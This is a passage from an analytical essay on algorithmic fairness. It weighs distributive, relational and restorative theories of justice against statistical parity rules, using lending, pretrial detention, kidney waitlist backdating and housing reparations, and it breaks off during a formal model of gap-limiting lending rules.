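*A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2019) tries to connect these theories to the statistical rules. The theories share the principle that equally deserving people should have the same prospects whatever their group. The rule that follows depends on what one takes as evidence of desert. If all applicants deserve a loan equally, the principle yields equal selection rates. If everyone who would repay is equally deserving, and likewise everyone who would default, it yields equal error rates. If the lender's prediction shows what people deserve, it requires approved applicants to repay at the same rate in each group. The impossibility result then looks like a conflict between moral assumptions that cannot all be true of the same applicants.

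Heidari and colleagues classed equal selection rates and equal error rates as versions of Rawls's principle. Arif Khan and colleagues reject this because Rawls was concerned with people's chances over a lifetime, not with single decisions. They place equal error rates under what Fishkin calls a "formal-plus" contest, which corrects for a test's tendency to underestimate some groups. The warrior society example supports their view, since a perfect test of strength makes no errors, and so has equal error rates, but the hungry still lose. Equal error rates can express Rawls's ideal only if the people who would succeed owe it to their talent and effort and not to their upbringing. The merit of Heidari and colleagues' approach is that it makes this assumption explicit, and in most lending the assumption looks false.

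Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, object more generally to matching parity rules with theories of distributive justice. Most of these theories concern what each individual should get, while parity rules compare groups. If a system gave every person exactly what the right theory required, comparing groups would reveal no further injustice. Real systems fall short of that ideal, and comparing groups can show whether the errors mainly affect one group. On this view, parity rules can signal possible injustice but do not define justice.

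Arif Khan and colleagues propose two procedures, which they illustrate with college admissions. Group A has much lower test scores than group B, and they assume that circumstances explain the whole difference. A single cut-off excludes almost everyone in group A. Alice is at the same percentile in group A as Bob is in group B.

The luck egalitarian procedure follows Roemer. The college adjusts each score for the applicant's circumstances, here by using the percentile, and then holds an ordinary contest on the adjusted scores. It admits both Alice and Bob and does nothing further. Under the Rawlsian procedure, the college makes the same adjustment but also considers what will happen to Alice and Bob next. Alice will probably have to work harder than Bob to do equally well, so the college also gives her tutoring and a scholarship. It accepts some loss now so that the two have equal prospects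 in the next contest.

The luck egalitarian procedure treats an applicant's percentile as a measure of effort, and the Rawlsian procedure treats it as a measure of talent. It measures neither cleanly, because a high percentile may come from both. Luck egalitarians should object to this, since a gifted but idle applicant can outrank a hard-working one of the same type. It matters less for Rawls, who wants equal prospects for people who match on talent and willingness taken together. The Rawlsian procedure is also safer when failure would seriously harm the applicant. If a college admits Alice without support, she may drop out, and if a bank lends to her without support, she may end up with a default on her record.

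### Lower risk scores for Black defendants

Zhang applies relational equality to the software that helps American judges decide whom to detain before trial. The software estimates the risk that a defendant will commit a crime if released. She argues that fairness requires it to lower the risk scores of Black defendants, even if the original scores were accurate. This would lead to more Black defendants being released.

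She distinguishes two ways in which errors can be unjust. Errors *concentrate* injustice when they fall more often on one group, as false positives did with COMPAS. They *compound* it when the same error does more damage to a group that already suffers injustice. If the software wrongly marked 20 per cent of harmless defendants as dangerous in both groups, its errors would no longer concentrate injustice, but they would still compound it. Where a neighbourhood already has many people in jail, each further detention does more harm to those who remain. Children lose parents, and churches and local associations lose members, which weakens the networks through which people find work.

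Detention also affects each capability on Anderson's list. It lasts between 5 and 200 days and exposes people to assault and disease. Detained defendants plead guilty almost three times faster than those released, and the resulting convictions make it harder to find a job. Detainees keep the right to vote but often cannot get the necessary forms. Seeing still more Black people in jail strengthens the public's association of Black people with crime.

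The obvious objection is that some of the additional people released will commit crimes. Zhang answers that detention causes crime too. She cites a 2018 study in which defendants detained for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested within two years than those released sooner. Green reads the same study more cautiously, as showing that detention prevents some crime in the short term and causes about as much later. Even that is enough for Zhang's argument, because it means releasing more people need not raise crime overall. Zhang adds that most offences by released defendants are not violent. In Washington, D.C., only 1 per cent of released defendants were involved in a violent offence before trial. She leaves the trade-off between fairness and safety to each jurisdiction's voters and does not say how far to lower the scores.

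Zhang's evidence supports adjusting scores more clearly than it supports adjusting them by race. Much of the compounding harm depends on how many people in a neighbourhood are already in jail. Adjusting by race would lower the score of a Black defendant from a place with few prisoners, but not that of a white defendant from a place with many. She accepts that the details should depend on local incarceration rates and that other communities might qualify. The argument from stigma depends on race, but it is harder to say how much one more detention adds to a stereotype.

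Kong thinks that both relational and distributive equality are needed, because neither alone can explain all of the harm. Her example is a lawsuit in which gay, lesbian and transgender video-makers alleged that YouTube's software had marked harmless videos as adult content because of words like "gay". Their lost advertising income was a distributive harm. The label also treated them as unfit for ordinary viewers, and repaying the money would not undo that. Nor could YouTube fix it by mislabelling other people's videos equally often, because respect is not a good that can be distributed.

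Kong recommends changing how people build and run such systems. For YouTube, this would mean asking the affected groups to help decide what counts as safe, showing users how the software flags videos, and continuing to collect complaints after the launch. She concedes that such harms are often hard to measure formally. Her proposals are sensible, but unlike Zhang's, they don't specify what decision the software should reach.

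### Looking beyond the single decision

Green makes the most ambitious argument for substantive equality, that it provides a way out of the conflict between parity rules. The impossibility result concerns decisions about individuals at one moment, in a society where the groups already differ. He thinks the result becomes a painful dilemma only when an oppressed group is more likely to have a trait that counts against people and the decision punishes those who have it. Reformers can try to change either condition.

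His *relational response* is to reduce the difference between the groups before anyone makes a decision. The *structural response* is to reduce what is at stake in the decision. In college admissions, the relational response would be to give Black children better schools, and the structural response would be to create more ways of living comfortably without a degree. People debating affirmative action usually take both the schools and the value of the degree as fixed and argue about who should get the places.

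His method has three steps:

1. Ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make it worse. If neither is true, the ordinary parity rules will do.
2. Look for relational and structural reforms.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms, accepting that it often won't.

For pretrial detention, reforms under the second step include detaining fewer people and improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which Green says reduce crime. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and have seen no increase in reoffending. Others give high-risk defendants support instead of jailing them. The third step is to use software for other tasks, such as clearing old criminal records or finding people who are entitled to help.

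How far substantive equality escapes the conflict depends on the response. The relational response aims to equalise base rates, which would meet one of the known exceptions to the impossibility result. Even partial success would help. In the earlier lending example, error rates were equal, but approved applicants repaid 80 per cent of the time in group a and 50 per cent in group b. If better schools and wages raised group b's base rate from 20 to 35 per cent, halfway to group a's, the repayment rate among its approved applicants would rise to about 68 per cent. Halving the difference in base rates would therefore cut the gap in repayment rates by more than half, from 30 percentage points to about 12. But these changes may take a generation, and the lender has to decide applications in the meantime.

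The structural response does not remove the mathematical conflict between parity rules, but it makes mistakes less harmful if a high-risk score leads to counselling instead of detention. This works well for detention decisions, where the state chooses how harshly to treat people, but badly for kidney allocation, because whoever misses out stays ill. Support programmes also have limited places, and using software to ration them would raise the same conflict with less at stake.

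Much of the conflict therefore moves from courts, which choose between two error rates, to legislatures, which choose between schools, policing and lower taxes. Green admits that his method does not escape all moral conflict and that its users will have to fight opponents of reform. The move still has some value because a legislature can build more housing or abolish a punishment, so one group's gain need not be another's loss, whereas a bank or a judge can only divide up the decisions in front of them. But Green does not give judges a rule for handling defendants until the legislature acts.

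Green's method is also difficult to audit, because an auditor cannot calculate whether a difference reflects a hierarchy. Green acknowledges that his questions have no neutral answers, and that supporters of the ordinary approach tend to answer no at the first step, even for pretrial detention. Institutions have an incentive to answer no, because doing so avoids the expensive reforms. Green would give disadvantaged communities a substantial say in the answer, which makes evasion harder but leaves an auditor with no standard to apply when the community and the institution disagree.

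Other versions of substantive equality are easier to check. Once a legislature has fixed the list of circumstances, an auditor with later records can test whether people at the same rank fare equally, as Roemer requires. A city can count the residents who lack housing, which is on Anderson's list. Esteem and domination are much harder to measure. A regulator that wants a single number can instead limit the gap between the groups' average scores, but it then checks only one circumstance and trusts that the rest of people's lives will improve with it.

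## The case for restorative justice

Suppose a bank spends ten years refusing creditworthy applicants because of their race and then adopts equal true positive rates. Its decisions now meet a standard of allocative equality. If the groups' circumstances later converge because the city builds better schools, defenders of substantive equality also have little to object to. But the people the bank turned away never got the houses they would have bought. The case for restorative justice is that the bank owes these people something, and that treating later applicants well does not compensate them.

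### Correcting a wrong between two parties

The classic account of such debts is in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which holds that a judge correcting a wrong should look only at the injury and treat the parties as equals, whether a good man has cheated a bad man or the other way round. Suppose two merchants have ten coins each and one steals three, which leaves them with thirteen and seven. The judge takes three coins from the thief and returns them to the victim. He would do the same if the victim were a hundred times richer than the thief, so a claim to correction does not depend on need.

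The idea that a wrongdoer gains what the victim loses fits theft better than discrimination. A bank that refuses a creditworthy borrower doesn't gain what she loses, and it gives up the interest she would have paid. Aristotle saw this difficulty and remarked that "gain" is an odd word for what someone gets by wounding another person. Modern theorists such as Jules Coleman start from the victim's loss instead. Coleman holds that whoever wrongfully causes a loss has a duty to make it good, even if they didn't profit from it.

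Anyone who wants a decision system to carry out that duty has to identify the victims, measure their loss, and decide who must repair it and when the repair ends. Parity rules require none of these steps, and neither does Roemer's rule, because it adjusts for the circumstances that held people back regardless of who caused them.

### Acknowledging the wrong

In restorative justice as Howard Zehr developed it, people respond to a crime by asking who has been hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to meet those needs, whereas a court asks which law the offender broke and what punishment he deserves. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite gave the community a larger role. He argued in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) that disapproval reduces crime when it comes from people who care about the offender and are ready to take him back, and that treating him as an outcast increases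 it.

Braithwaite thought companies could go through the same process. In *Restorative Justice and Responsive Regulation* (2002), he describes an Australian insurer, Colonial Mutual, whose agents had sold worthless policies in remote Aboriginal communities. Senior managers stayed in one of these communities and listened to the people their company had cheated. The company then compensated about 2,000 policyholders and paid for consumer education. Software could have found the policyholders and calculated their refunds, but people had to attend the meetings.

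Few companies provide a remedy after an AI system does harm. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 reported incidents. In 51 per cent, those responsible made some kind of statement, but only 15 per cent led to any remedy and 6 per cent mentioned compensation. The data come mostly from public sources such as news articles, which can miss private settlements, so the true rate of remedy may be somewhat higher.

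The American philosopher Margaret Urban Walker extended restorative justice from single crimes to historical wrongs. Correcting a theft assumes that the judge can return the parties to an acceptable earlier state. After slavery and segregation there is no such state, because American banks had never treated Black families as equals. For Walker, restoring a relationship therefore means bringing it up to a decent standard, even one it never met before. As Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) summarise her view in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, the aim is to counter the threat that victims will go on meeting neglect or contempt, rather than to undo the past. The responsible party must acknowledge the wrong and offer repair as something it owes.

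Walker and Coleman would disagree about how much a bank repairs by quietly lowering its approval threshold for families it once refused. For Coleman, the bank has repaired the loss to the extent that the new loans make up for it. Walker would say the bank has barely begun to make repair, because the families cannot tell whether the loans are reparations or ordinary marketing.

### Paying a debt or building a just order

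In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues that slavery and colonialism built a worldwide system that still passes down advantages and disadvantages in the same pattern. He argues that reparations should build a just order to replace this system, which is a larger task than compensating victims or restoring their standing. He uses history mainly to decide who should bear the burden, assigning a larger share to those who inherited the advantages. Climate policy is central to his proposal because climate change threatens to deepen the same inequalities.

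This view avoids working out how each descendant would have lived if history had gone differently. That calculation also runs into the non-identity problem, because many descendants would not exist in that alternative history. Some evidence also suggests that the effects of one-off payments would not last. *Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022), a study of American housing, cites research by Ellora Derenoncourt and co-authors on the wealth gap between Black and white Americans from 1860 to 2020. The gap narrowed for decades after slavery ended but had almost stopped closing by 1950. A lump sum might not close it now, because the two groups still build up wealth at different rates.

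That objection to lump sums is strong if their purpose is lasting equality, but weak if it is to pay a debt. A thief owes a stolen car to its owner even if the owner will crash it next week.

Táíwò's approach can miss individual victims. For example, a bank may have turned down a woman in 1960 because of her race, and she may have since become rich. Compensation would benefit her, but building a just order may not, even though she can name the bank and the year.

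### Whether an old wrong can lapse

Jeremy Waldron's *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) presents the strongest challenge to historical claims. Waldron imagines groups living on a savanna, each with its own waterhole and enough water for all. One group, out of greed, unjustly forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except that one. The intruders would die without it, so justice now requires that they be allowed to share it. Circumstances have superseded the original injustice even though no one has repaired it.

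Waldron thought the same could happen to land that colonists took. Populations have grown, and people who had no part in the taking now depend on the land. He also doubted that anybody can calculate what victims lost. If the owners had kept their land, they might have farmed it, sold it or gambled it away, and there is no fact about which they would have freely chosen.

The argument is narrower than its title suggests, because it works only if the present holders need what they hold. If the wrongdoers' heirs are rich and the victims' heirs are poor, the change in circumstances gives the rich no new claim, and Waldron did not say that it does. The drought also does not cancel what the intruders owe for the water they took before it came. The case for acknowledging the wrong also remains, and Waldron himself defended symbolic payments, like those to interned Japanese Americans, as a way for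 a country to show that it takes the wrong seriously.

Another reply is that many old wrongs never stopped. In *Enduring Injustice* (2012), Jeff Spinner-Halev separates injustices that are over from those that persist. If banks refused a family a loan in 1950 and overcharged it in 2005, the family has a recent claim as well as an old one that might have lapsed.

In decision systems, old claims are strongest when the loss is easy to calculate and the harm continues. Both conditions are more likely when an institution still ranks people by a number that its own past practices distorted.

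### Algorithmic reparation

The proposal to build redress into software comes from Davis, Williams and Yang's *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They accuse the field of fair machine learning of "algorithmic idealism", meaning that it treats society as a meritocracy with a few errors. They would give up fairness as the goal and direct resources to people institutions have systematically denied.

Their main example is a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company left gender out but trained the tool on ten years of its own mostly male hiring. The tool marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as a degree from a women's college, and Amazon eventually dropped it. Davis, Williams and Yang would put gender back in. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower those of applicants who fit the stereotype of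 the white male engineer. For COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, they suggest a higher threshold for classing Black defendants as high risk, with adjustments for heavy policing of poor neighbourhoods. If no such design works, they would not use machine learning for the decision.

Legal reparation requires an identifiable culprit, an identifiable victim and a demonstrable link between them. Davis, Williams and Yang drop all three requirements. They argue that oppression spreads through laws, institutions, language and habits, so searching for one guilty party misses most of it. They acknowledge that some theorists consider "reparation" the wrong word for this, but reply that the legal concept is too narrow to cover these harms.

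They are right that much harm has no single culprit, but dropping the culprit and the victim has serious drawbacks. The reparative version of Amazon's tool would help future applicants but do nothing for the women the original marked down in 2015. The applicants who lose out under it may have had nothing to do with the earlier hiring. The COMPAS proposal is also much like Marilyn Zhang's, which she based on relational equality without appealing to a debt. The resulting software might be a good idea, but the argument for it is mostly one of substantive equality, with history as the explanation for why people are unequal.

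Davis and Williams have since developed the idea at book length in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026). They sketch speculative designs for a reparative dating app for Black women and femmes and for a legal paradigm they call "power-to-prove".

Aurora Zhang's *Redress and Worldmaking* (2023) shows that "restorative justice" covers two different programmes for housing. Redress makes up for particular past harms, while worldmaking is Táíwò's project of building a just order. A designer who wants redress needs to know which families a policy shut out and what they lost, and could use software to match old maps and deeds to living people. A designer who wants worldmaking starts with how housing ought to work. She might use the same data to show tenants which landlords evict most often, or to help a city decide where to build. Those tools would help current residents whether or not a bank had refused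 their grandparents a loan.

### Giving back time on the kidney list

The clearest working example of redress in a decision system is in American kidney transplants. Hospitals estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. This measure, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), falls as the kidneys fail. An adult who is not on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time once their eGFR drops to 20, and waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney.

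In *Is the patient Black?* (2025), the news site The Markup reported that a race-based calculation had delayed Black patients' kidney transplants for years. Formulas of this kind raised the estimate of Black patients' kidney function, and a widely used one from 2009 multiplied it by 1.159. Patients began to earn waiting time when their estimate fell to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 17.5 without the multiplier scored 20.3, so she earned no waiting time until the figure without the multiplier fell to about 17.3. If her kidneys were losing two points a year, the multiplier delayed the start of her waiting time by about 16 months.

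Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. They found that patients reached the threshold sooner when the estimate left out race, and that the common estimates poorly matched directly measured kidney function.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, prohibited race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. That protected new patients but left existing ones behind people they should have been ahead of. In December 2022, OPTN's board voted unanimously to make hospitals backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had disadvantaged. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, these candidates receive the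 time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation. Under the *FAQs about eGFR waiting time modifications* (2024), the hospital must document that a candidate's eGFR was over 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. The candidate's waiting time then runs from the date of that result.

Waldron's worry about calculating losses does not apply to this rule. The patient's loss is the earlier place in the queue that she lost because of the formula, and old blood tests show when she should have had it, so nobody has to guess what she would have done with it.

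By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had had waiting time restored under a wait-time modification policy, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). They regained a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The figures come from a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who compared transplant rates before and after the policy. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

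The rule gave many patients nothing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes one hospital where 274 Black patients were eligible. About 40 per cent received time back, but 38 per cent had no suitable laboratory record, and nine patients had already died. The rule also doesn't help anyone whose doctor, misled by a high estimate of kidney function, never referred them to the list. Requiring proof keeps the remedy accurate, but here it excludes patients because hospitals and laboratories didn't keep the records they should have kept.

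Other people in the queue can also lose out, because a kidney that goes to one candidate cannot go to another. About 31 per cent of the candidates in Khazanchi's study were Black. If the supply of kidneys had stayed fixed, Black candidates' gain of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for everybody else. The study instead found a small rise of 0.6 per 1,000 for the others, which was not statistically significant. HCPLive (2026) also reports a slight general increase in transplant rates over the period, which could have hidden a loss of this size. The study is therefore good evidence that the policy did not badly hurt other patients, but not that they lost nothing.

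Those patients did no wrong, and Aristotle's judge would not normally make them give anything up. The best answer is that a queue works like his divided line. When the formula held one candidate back, others moved ahead of her and gained exactly the places she lost. Backdating restores the order they should have been in all along, so no one ends up behind a person who would have been behind them under a race-neutral formula.

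The answer doesn't cover the institutions that chose and used the formula. They bear the cost of searching their records but do not compensate patients for extra months of illness or dialysis, as some patients want them to. Caulder (2026), in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, reports that a Black veteran can proceed with a discrimination claim over his delay. The defendant is the United Network for Organ Sharing, a non-profit that has long run the transplant network under contract. It has also asked to leave a proposed class action, arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. That defence illustrates Davis, Williams and Yang's point about diffuse harm, since researchers wrote the formula, laboratories and hospitals applied it, and the network built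 the threshold around the result.

The repair ends for an individual when the hospital corrects her date, but the programme lasts longer. Hospitals had to finish reviewing their existing lists by 3 January 2024, but SRTR (2024), a body that analyses transplant data, notes that they must keep checking newly listed candidates. That duty should end as the last patients with affected records leave the list, whatever the groups' transplant rates are by then.

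In 2026, ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reported that the gains had stalled and that experts blamed remaining barriers to getting on the list. Khazanchi's figures give some reason for caution about this account. After the initial jump, transplant rates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month among both Black candidates and everyone else, so the decline does not look specific to the people who got time back. A stalled transplant rate is also no evidence that these candidates are still owed a debt, though it may justify further help on grounds of substantive equality.

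Backdating waiting time has so far attracted less opposition than some newer policies. Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices* reports that a conservative legal group attacked a different kidney rule, a federal payment model for transplant hospitals, as racially discriminatory.

### Putting a price on refused mortgages

Housing is much harder because the wrongs are older and many institutions took part. So and colleagues first look for the lasting effect of past discrimination, then estimate what it would cost to reverse today's refusals.

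To study the past, So and colleagues use maps that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew in the 1930s. The agency graded neighbourhoods from A to D by risk to lenders, and gave the D grade to areas where Black people and immigrants lived. So and colleagues compared D-grade areas with better-graded ones no more than 15 kilometres away, weighting the data so that the two groups were alike in 1940. In the 1940s, homes bought in D-grade areas had ten-year returns 16 to 20 percentage points lower than homes bought in similar areas nearby. The difference disappeared after the Fair Housing Act of 1968, but by 2016, after the foreclosure crisis, it was about as large as before the Act.

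If this is right, the harm did not simply fade until circumstances superseded it. But the method cannot rule out differences between the neighbourhoods that the census did not record. Historians also dispute how much the maps influenced lenders, since another agency, the Federal Housing Administration, controlled mortgage insurance. Accepting this, So and colleagues treat the maps as a sign of how officials and estate agents saw these places rather than as the sole cause of the harm.

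For the present day, they trained a model on American mortgage applications from 2020 to predict who would get a prime loan, one at close to the best available interest rate. They left out race, as lenders must. For each Black applicant the model refused, they then looked for a larger down payment or a reduction in monthly debts that would reverse the decision. For instance, someone refused an $85,000 loan for a $100,000 house might be approved for $80,000, so reversing the refusal would cost $5,000.

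| | Conventional loans | Government-insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused by the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that money could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Total cost of down payments | $891 million | None would work |
| Total cost of debt relief, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |
| Average down payment needed | $41,256 | None would work |
| Average debt relief needed, per month | $205 | $578 |

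So and colleagues used the same method to test a real programme. Evanston, a city near Chicago, offers $25,000 for housing to Black residents who lived there between 1919 and 1968 or whose ancestors did. Using mortgage applications from the surrounding county, they estimate that putting $25,000 towards a down payment would reverse only 27 per cent of refusals for conventional loans, while spending it on debts over two years would reverse 67 per cent of refusals for government-insured loans. They suggest that Evanston may need to offer more. These percentages are rough because the county's applicants may differ from the people Evanston's programme covers and the mortgage data contain no credit scores.

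The second calculation has little connection to the first. It covers every Black applicant the model refused in 2020, including those whose families never lived in a D-grade area, and it measures the price of a loan today, not what discrimination cost anyone. A family that lost a great deal but now has good credit would receive nothing, because lenders do not refuse it, while a recent Black immigrant who was refused a loan might receive $40,000. Governments would pay, which is defensible because government policy was a large part of the wrong. But So and colleagues do not specify when the debt would be settled. Their standard of success is closing the wealth gap.

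The sequel, So and D'Ignazio's *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (2023), models special lending programmes and finds that a national race-conscious version would be two to three times as effective as existing programmes at closing the racial gap in housing wealth. A supporter of substantive equality could use this result too, unchanged.

Evanston's rule is closer to reparation than the model used to test it, because the rule specifies a place, a period and a group of victims, and Evanston pays for what happened in the city. If reparation is the payment of a debt, the model's finding that $25,000 is too little to get most people a conventional loan doesn't show that the payment is too small. To show that, one would need to estimate what Evanston's policies cost the families who lived under them.

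### Correcting only one's own share

Ho and Xiang propose a narrower duty in *Affirmative Algorithms: The Legal Grounds for Fairness as Awareness* (2020), which shares its main title with Marilyn Zhang's paper. Under it, an institution should adjust its software for race only to the extent that its own past discrimination causes the present disparity. They take the idea from American court cases on government contracts, where it serves as a legal justification, but it also makes sense as a moral rule.

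Suppose a city scores bids for building work partly on experience with public projects, and Black-owned firms average 12 points less than white-owned ones. For decades the city kept Black-owned firms off its list of bidders, and a careful study attributes five of the 12 points to that exclusion. The other seven come from differences in family wealth and access to bank loans. Under Ho and Xiang's proposal, the city can correct for only the five points. As the effect of the old exclusion shrinks to three points and then to none, the correction shrinks with it.

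Of the three designs, this one comes closest to Aristotle's. The institution that did the wrong repairs it, in proportion to the harm, and stops when the harm is gone. White-owned firms that lose contracts can still object that the burden falls on them, but the city can answer, as with the kidney list, that it is taking back an advantage they got from its own misconduct. Ho and Xiang add that their rule rewards institutions for investigating their own bias, whereas a ban on considering race encourages them to ignore it. But a city that proves its past discrimination well enough to justify a correction also gives potential plaintiffs much of what they need to sue it.

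The main weakness is the difficulty of proving causation. Attributing five points to the city and seven to everything else requires knowing how the firms would have grown without the exclusion, which is the problem Waldron raised. Responsibility is also divided among many institutions. If twenty banks each caused a twentieth of a gap, twenty small corrections would in principle add up to a full one. But some of the banks will have closed, and a twentieth of a gap may be too small for any study to detect, so each remaining bank could truthfully report that it found nothing to correct.

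What an institution owes also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. A court that uses COMPAS may never have discriminated, although the police whose arrests fed the software did. If the court is the responsible institution, it owes no correction, but a county that runs both the court and the police might owe a large one. Davis, Williams and Yang would say that this shows why a search for culprits fails. It could equally be a reason to make the government as a whole responsible for the correction, since it outlives its agencies and can raise taxes.

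### When closing a gap counts as repair

The repair that banks owe depends on how much of the score gap they caused, but a limit on the gap reflects only how much inequality the regulator will tolerate. Consider a gap of 50 points, of which 30 come from banks' past refusals and 20 from the closure of a factory that mostly employed one group. If the regulator allows a gap of 10 points, lenders must close 40, which is more than the banks caused. If it allows 40 points, lenders can stop after closing 10, which leaves most of the banks' harm unrepaired.

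Supporters of such rules can reasonably reply that ending the effects of a wrong is part of repairing it. The United Nations' 2005 principles on reparation for gross violations of human rights list measures to stop continuing violations alongside restitution and compensation. A credit score lowered by past discrimination harms the applicant again each time a lender relies on it. A bank that apologised and paid compensation but kept using those scores would repeat the injury it claimed to have repaired. On this view, a lending system repairs the wrong by narrowing the gap, whatever the rule's formula leaves out.

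The reply succeeds for whatever part of the gap the lenders wrongfully caused. The rule can then carry out part of a programme of reparation that someone else has justified, much as the kidney network's software carries out its board's earlier decision about who was wronged and by how much. The rule would still not provide compensation for the lost years or any acknowledgement of the wrong.

Closing a gap also does not guarantee that the victims benefit. The kidney rule gives each affected patient back the time she lost, whereas a limit on average scores lets lenders choose which members of a group to help. A lender that has to raise an average will look for the people whose scores are easiest to raise, and they may be young borrowers or recent arrivals whom no bank ever refused.

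## Rules that limit the gap a decision leaves behind

A limit on the score gap caps how far apart two groups' average scores may end up, but it lets the lender choose how to comply. The lender can help the lower-scoring group catch up or hold the higher-scoring group back, and the second is often cheaper.

### The model

Jabbari and Wang give each person a single score x and assume that people with higher scores are more likely to succeed. The probability of success, p(x), depends on the score but not on the group. A success earns the lender U⁺ and raises the borrower's score by C⁺. A failure changes them by U⁻ and C⁻, which are both negative. The lender's expected profit u and the expected change in score Δ are therefore

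u(x) = p(x)U⁺ + (1 − p(x))U⁻

Δ(x) = p(x)C⁺ + (1 − p(x))C⁻

An applicant whom the lender refuses keeps the same score and brings in nothing.

Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1.5 on a default, while the borrower's score goes up or down by 10. If the chance of repayment is the score divided by 100, the lender breaks even at a score of 60 and the borrower at 50. Jabbari and Wang sort applicants into four categories by who can expect to gain from the loan.

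| Category | Lender expects | Borrower's score should | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | A profit | Rise | 60 and above |
| Extractive | A profit | Fall | None |
| Investment | A loss | Rise | 50 to 59 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | A loss | Fall | Below 50 |

They assume that the extractive category is empty, because lenders need a higher chance of success than borrowers do. This excludes lenders that profit from loans that damage their customers' finances.

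Write μ′_A and μ′_B for the groups' expected average scores after the decisions. The gap limit is

|μ′_A − μ′_B| ≤ α

and the lender picks the most profitable policy that satisfies it. The rule compares where the groups stand after the decisions, whereas the return parity of Chi and colleagues compares what the groups have received along the way.

### One round of lending

Suppose groups A and B are the same size. Half of group A score 80 and the rest score 55. In group B, 20 per cent score 80 and the rest score 55. The averages are 67.5 and 60, so the gap starts at 7.5. A loan to someone at 80 earns the lender 0.5 on average and raises the borrower's score by 6. A loan to someone at 55 loses the lender 0.125 on average and raises the borrower's score by 1.

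A lender that cares only about profit approves everyone with a score of 80. Group A has more people at that score, so its average rises by 3 points while group B's rises by 1.2, and the gap between the groups' averages grows to 9.3 points. The table compares this policy with others. Where a rule can be met in several ways, the table shows the most profitable one.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap afterwards | Profit per applicant |
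|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 50% | 20% | 9.3 | 0.175 |
| Equal selection rates | 50% | 50% | 9.0 | 0.156 |
| Equal true positive rates | 50% | 56% | 8.9 | 0.153 |
| Profit only, plus everyone else in B | 50% | 100% | 8.5 | 0.125 |
| Everyone in both groups | 100% | 100% | 9.0 | 0.094 |
| Gap limit of 7.5 | 20% | 20% | 7.5 | 0.100 |

Both parity rules leave a slightly smaller gap than profit-seeking does, but the gap is still wider than it was at the start. Lending to every member of group B also widens it. People at 80 gain six times as much from a loan as people at 55, and group A has too many people at 80 for group B to gain as much.

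Under the gap limit, the lender stops the gap from growing by refusing 60 per cent of group A's high scorers. Nobody in group B gets a loan that the profit-seeking lender would not have made. Both groups have an approval rate of 20 per cent because A's rate has fallen to B's.

### Investing or refusing

Jabbari and Wang's formula only limits the difference between groups, which the lender can reduce by either raising the lower-scoring group or lowering the higher-scoring one. The rule therefore does not oblige the lender to invest in the lower-scoring group, contrary to their remark.

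In the example, refusing a high scorer in A gives up 0.5 of profit and prevents a rise of 6 points, which costs about 0.083 per point. Lending to someone at 55 in B costs 0.125 for one point, so the lender starts with refusals. As the regulator tightens the limit, the lender refuses more of group A, until it lends to nobody in A at a limit of 6.3. It starts to invest in B only when the limit is below 6.3. The smallest gap it can reach is 5.5, by lending to everyone in B and no one in A, which leaves it with zero profit.

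The lender could also meet the limit of 7.5 by approving everybody in B and refusing only a third of A's high scorers. Profit would fall from 0.100 to 0.083, but the groups' averages would end at 69.5 and 62.0 instead of 68.7 and 61.2. Both groups would be better off on average, and the gap would be the same. Because the rule limits only the gap, it gives the lender no reason to choose this less profitable plan.

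The remark about investment is true in some cases. Lending to someone with a score of 57 costs the lender only about 0.054 per point, so it would make that loan before refusing anyone at 80. The two costs are equal at a score of 56. A point or two of credit score can therefore determine whether the rule leads to investment or to refusals, which makes it awkward to call the rule restorative.

A regulator that wants investment would do better to require it directly, for instance by forbidding a lender to refuse anyone it would have approved without the rule. In the example, the smallest gap the lender could then reach in one round is 8.5. The rule would have to allow the gap to widen at first.

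Jabbari and Wang prove that at least one best policy under the gap limit sets a threshold for each group, with a lottery among people exactly at the threshold if necessary. Here both thresholds are 80. Every applicant in B with that score gets a loan, while applicants in A with the same score are equally likely to repay but have a 40 per cent chance of getting one.

### What a single round can cost

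The *price of fairness* is the largest share of its best attainable profit that a lender can lose to a fairness rule, taken over all possible cases:

price of fairness = max [1 − (best profit under the rule) / (best profit without it)]

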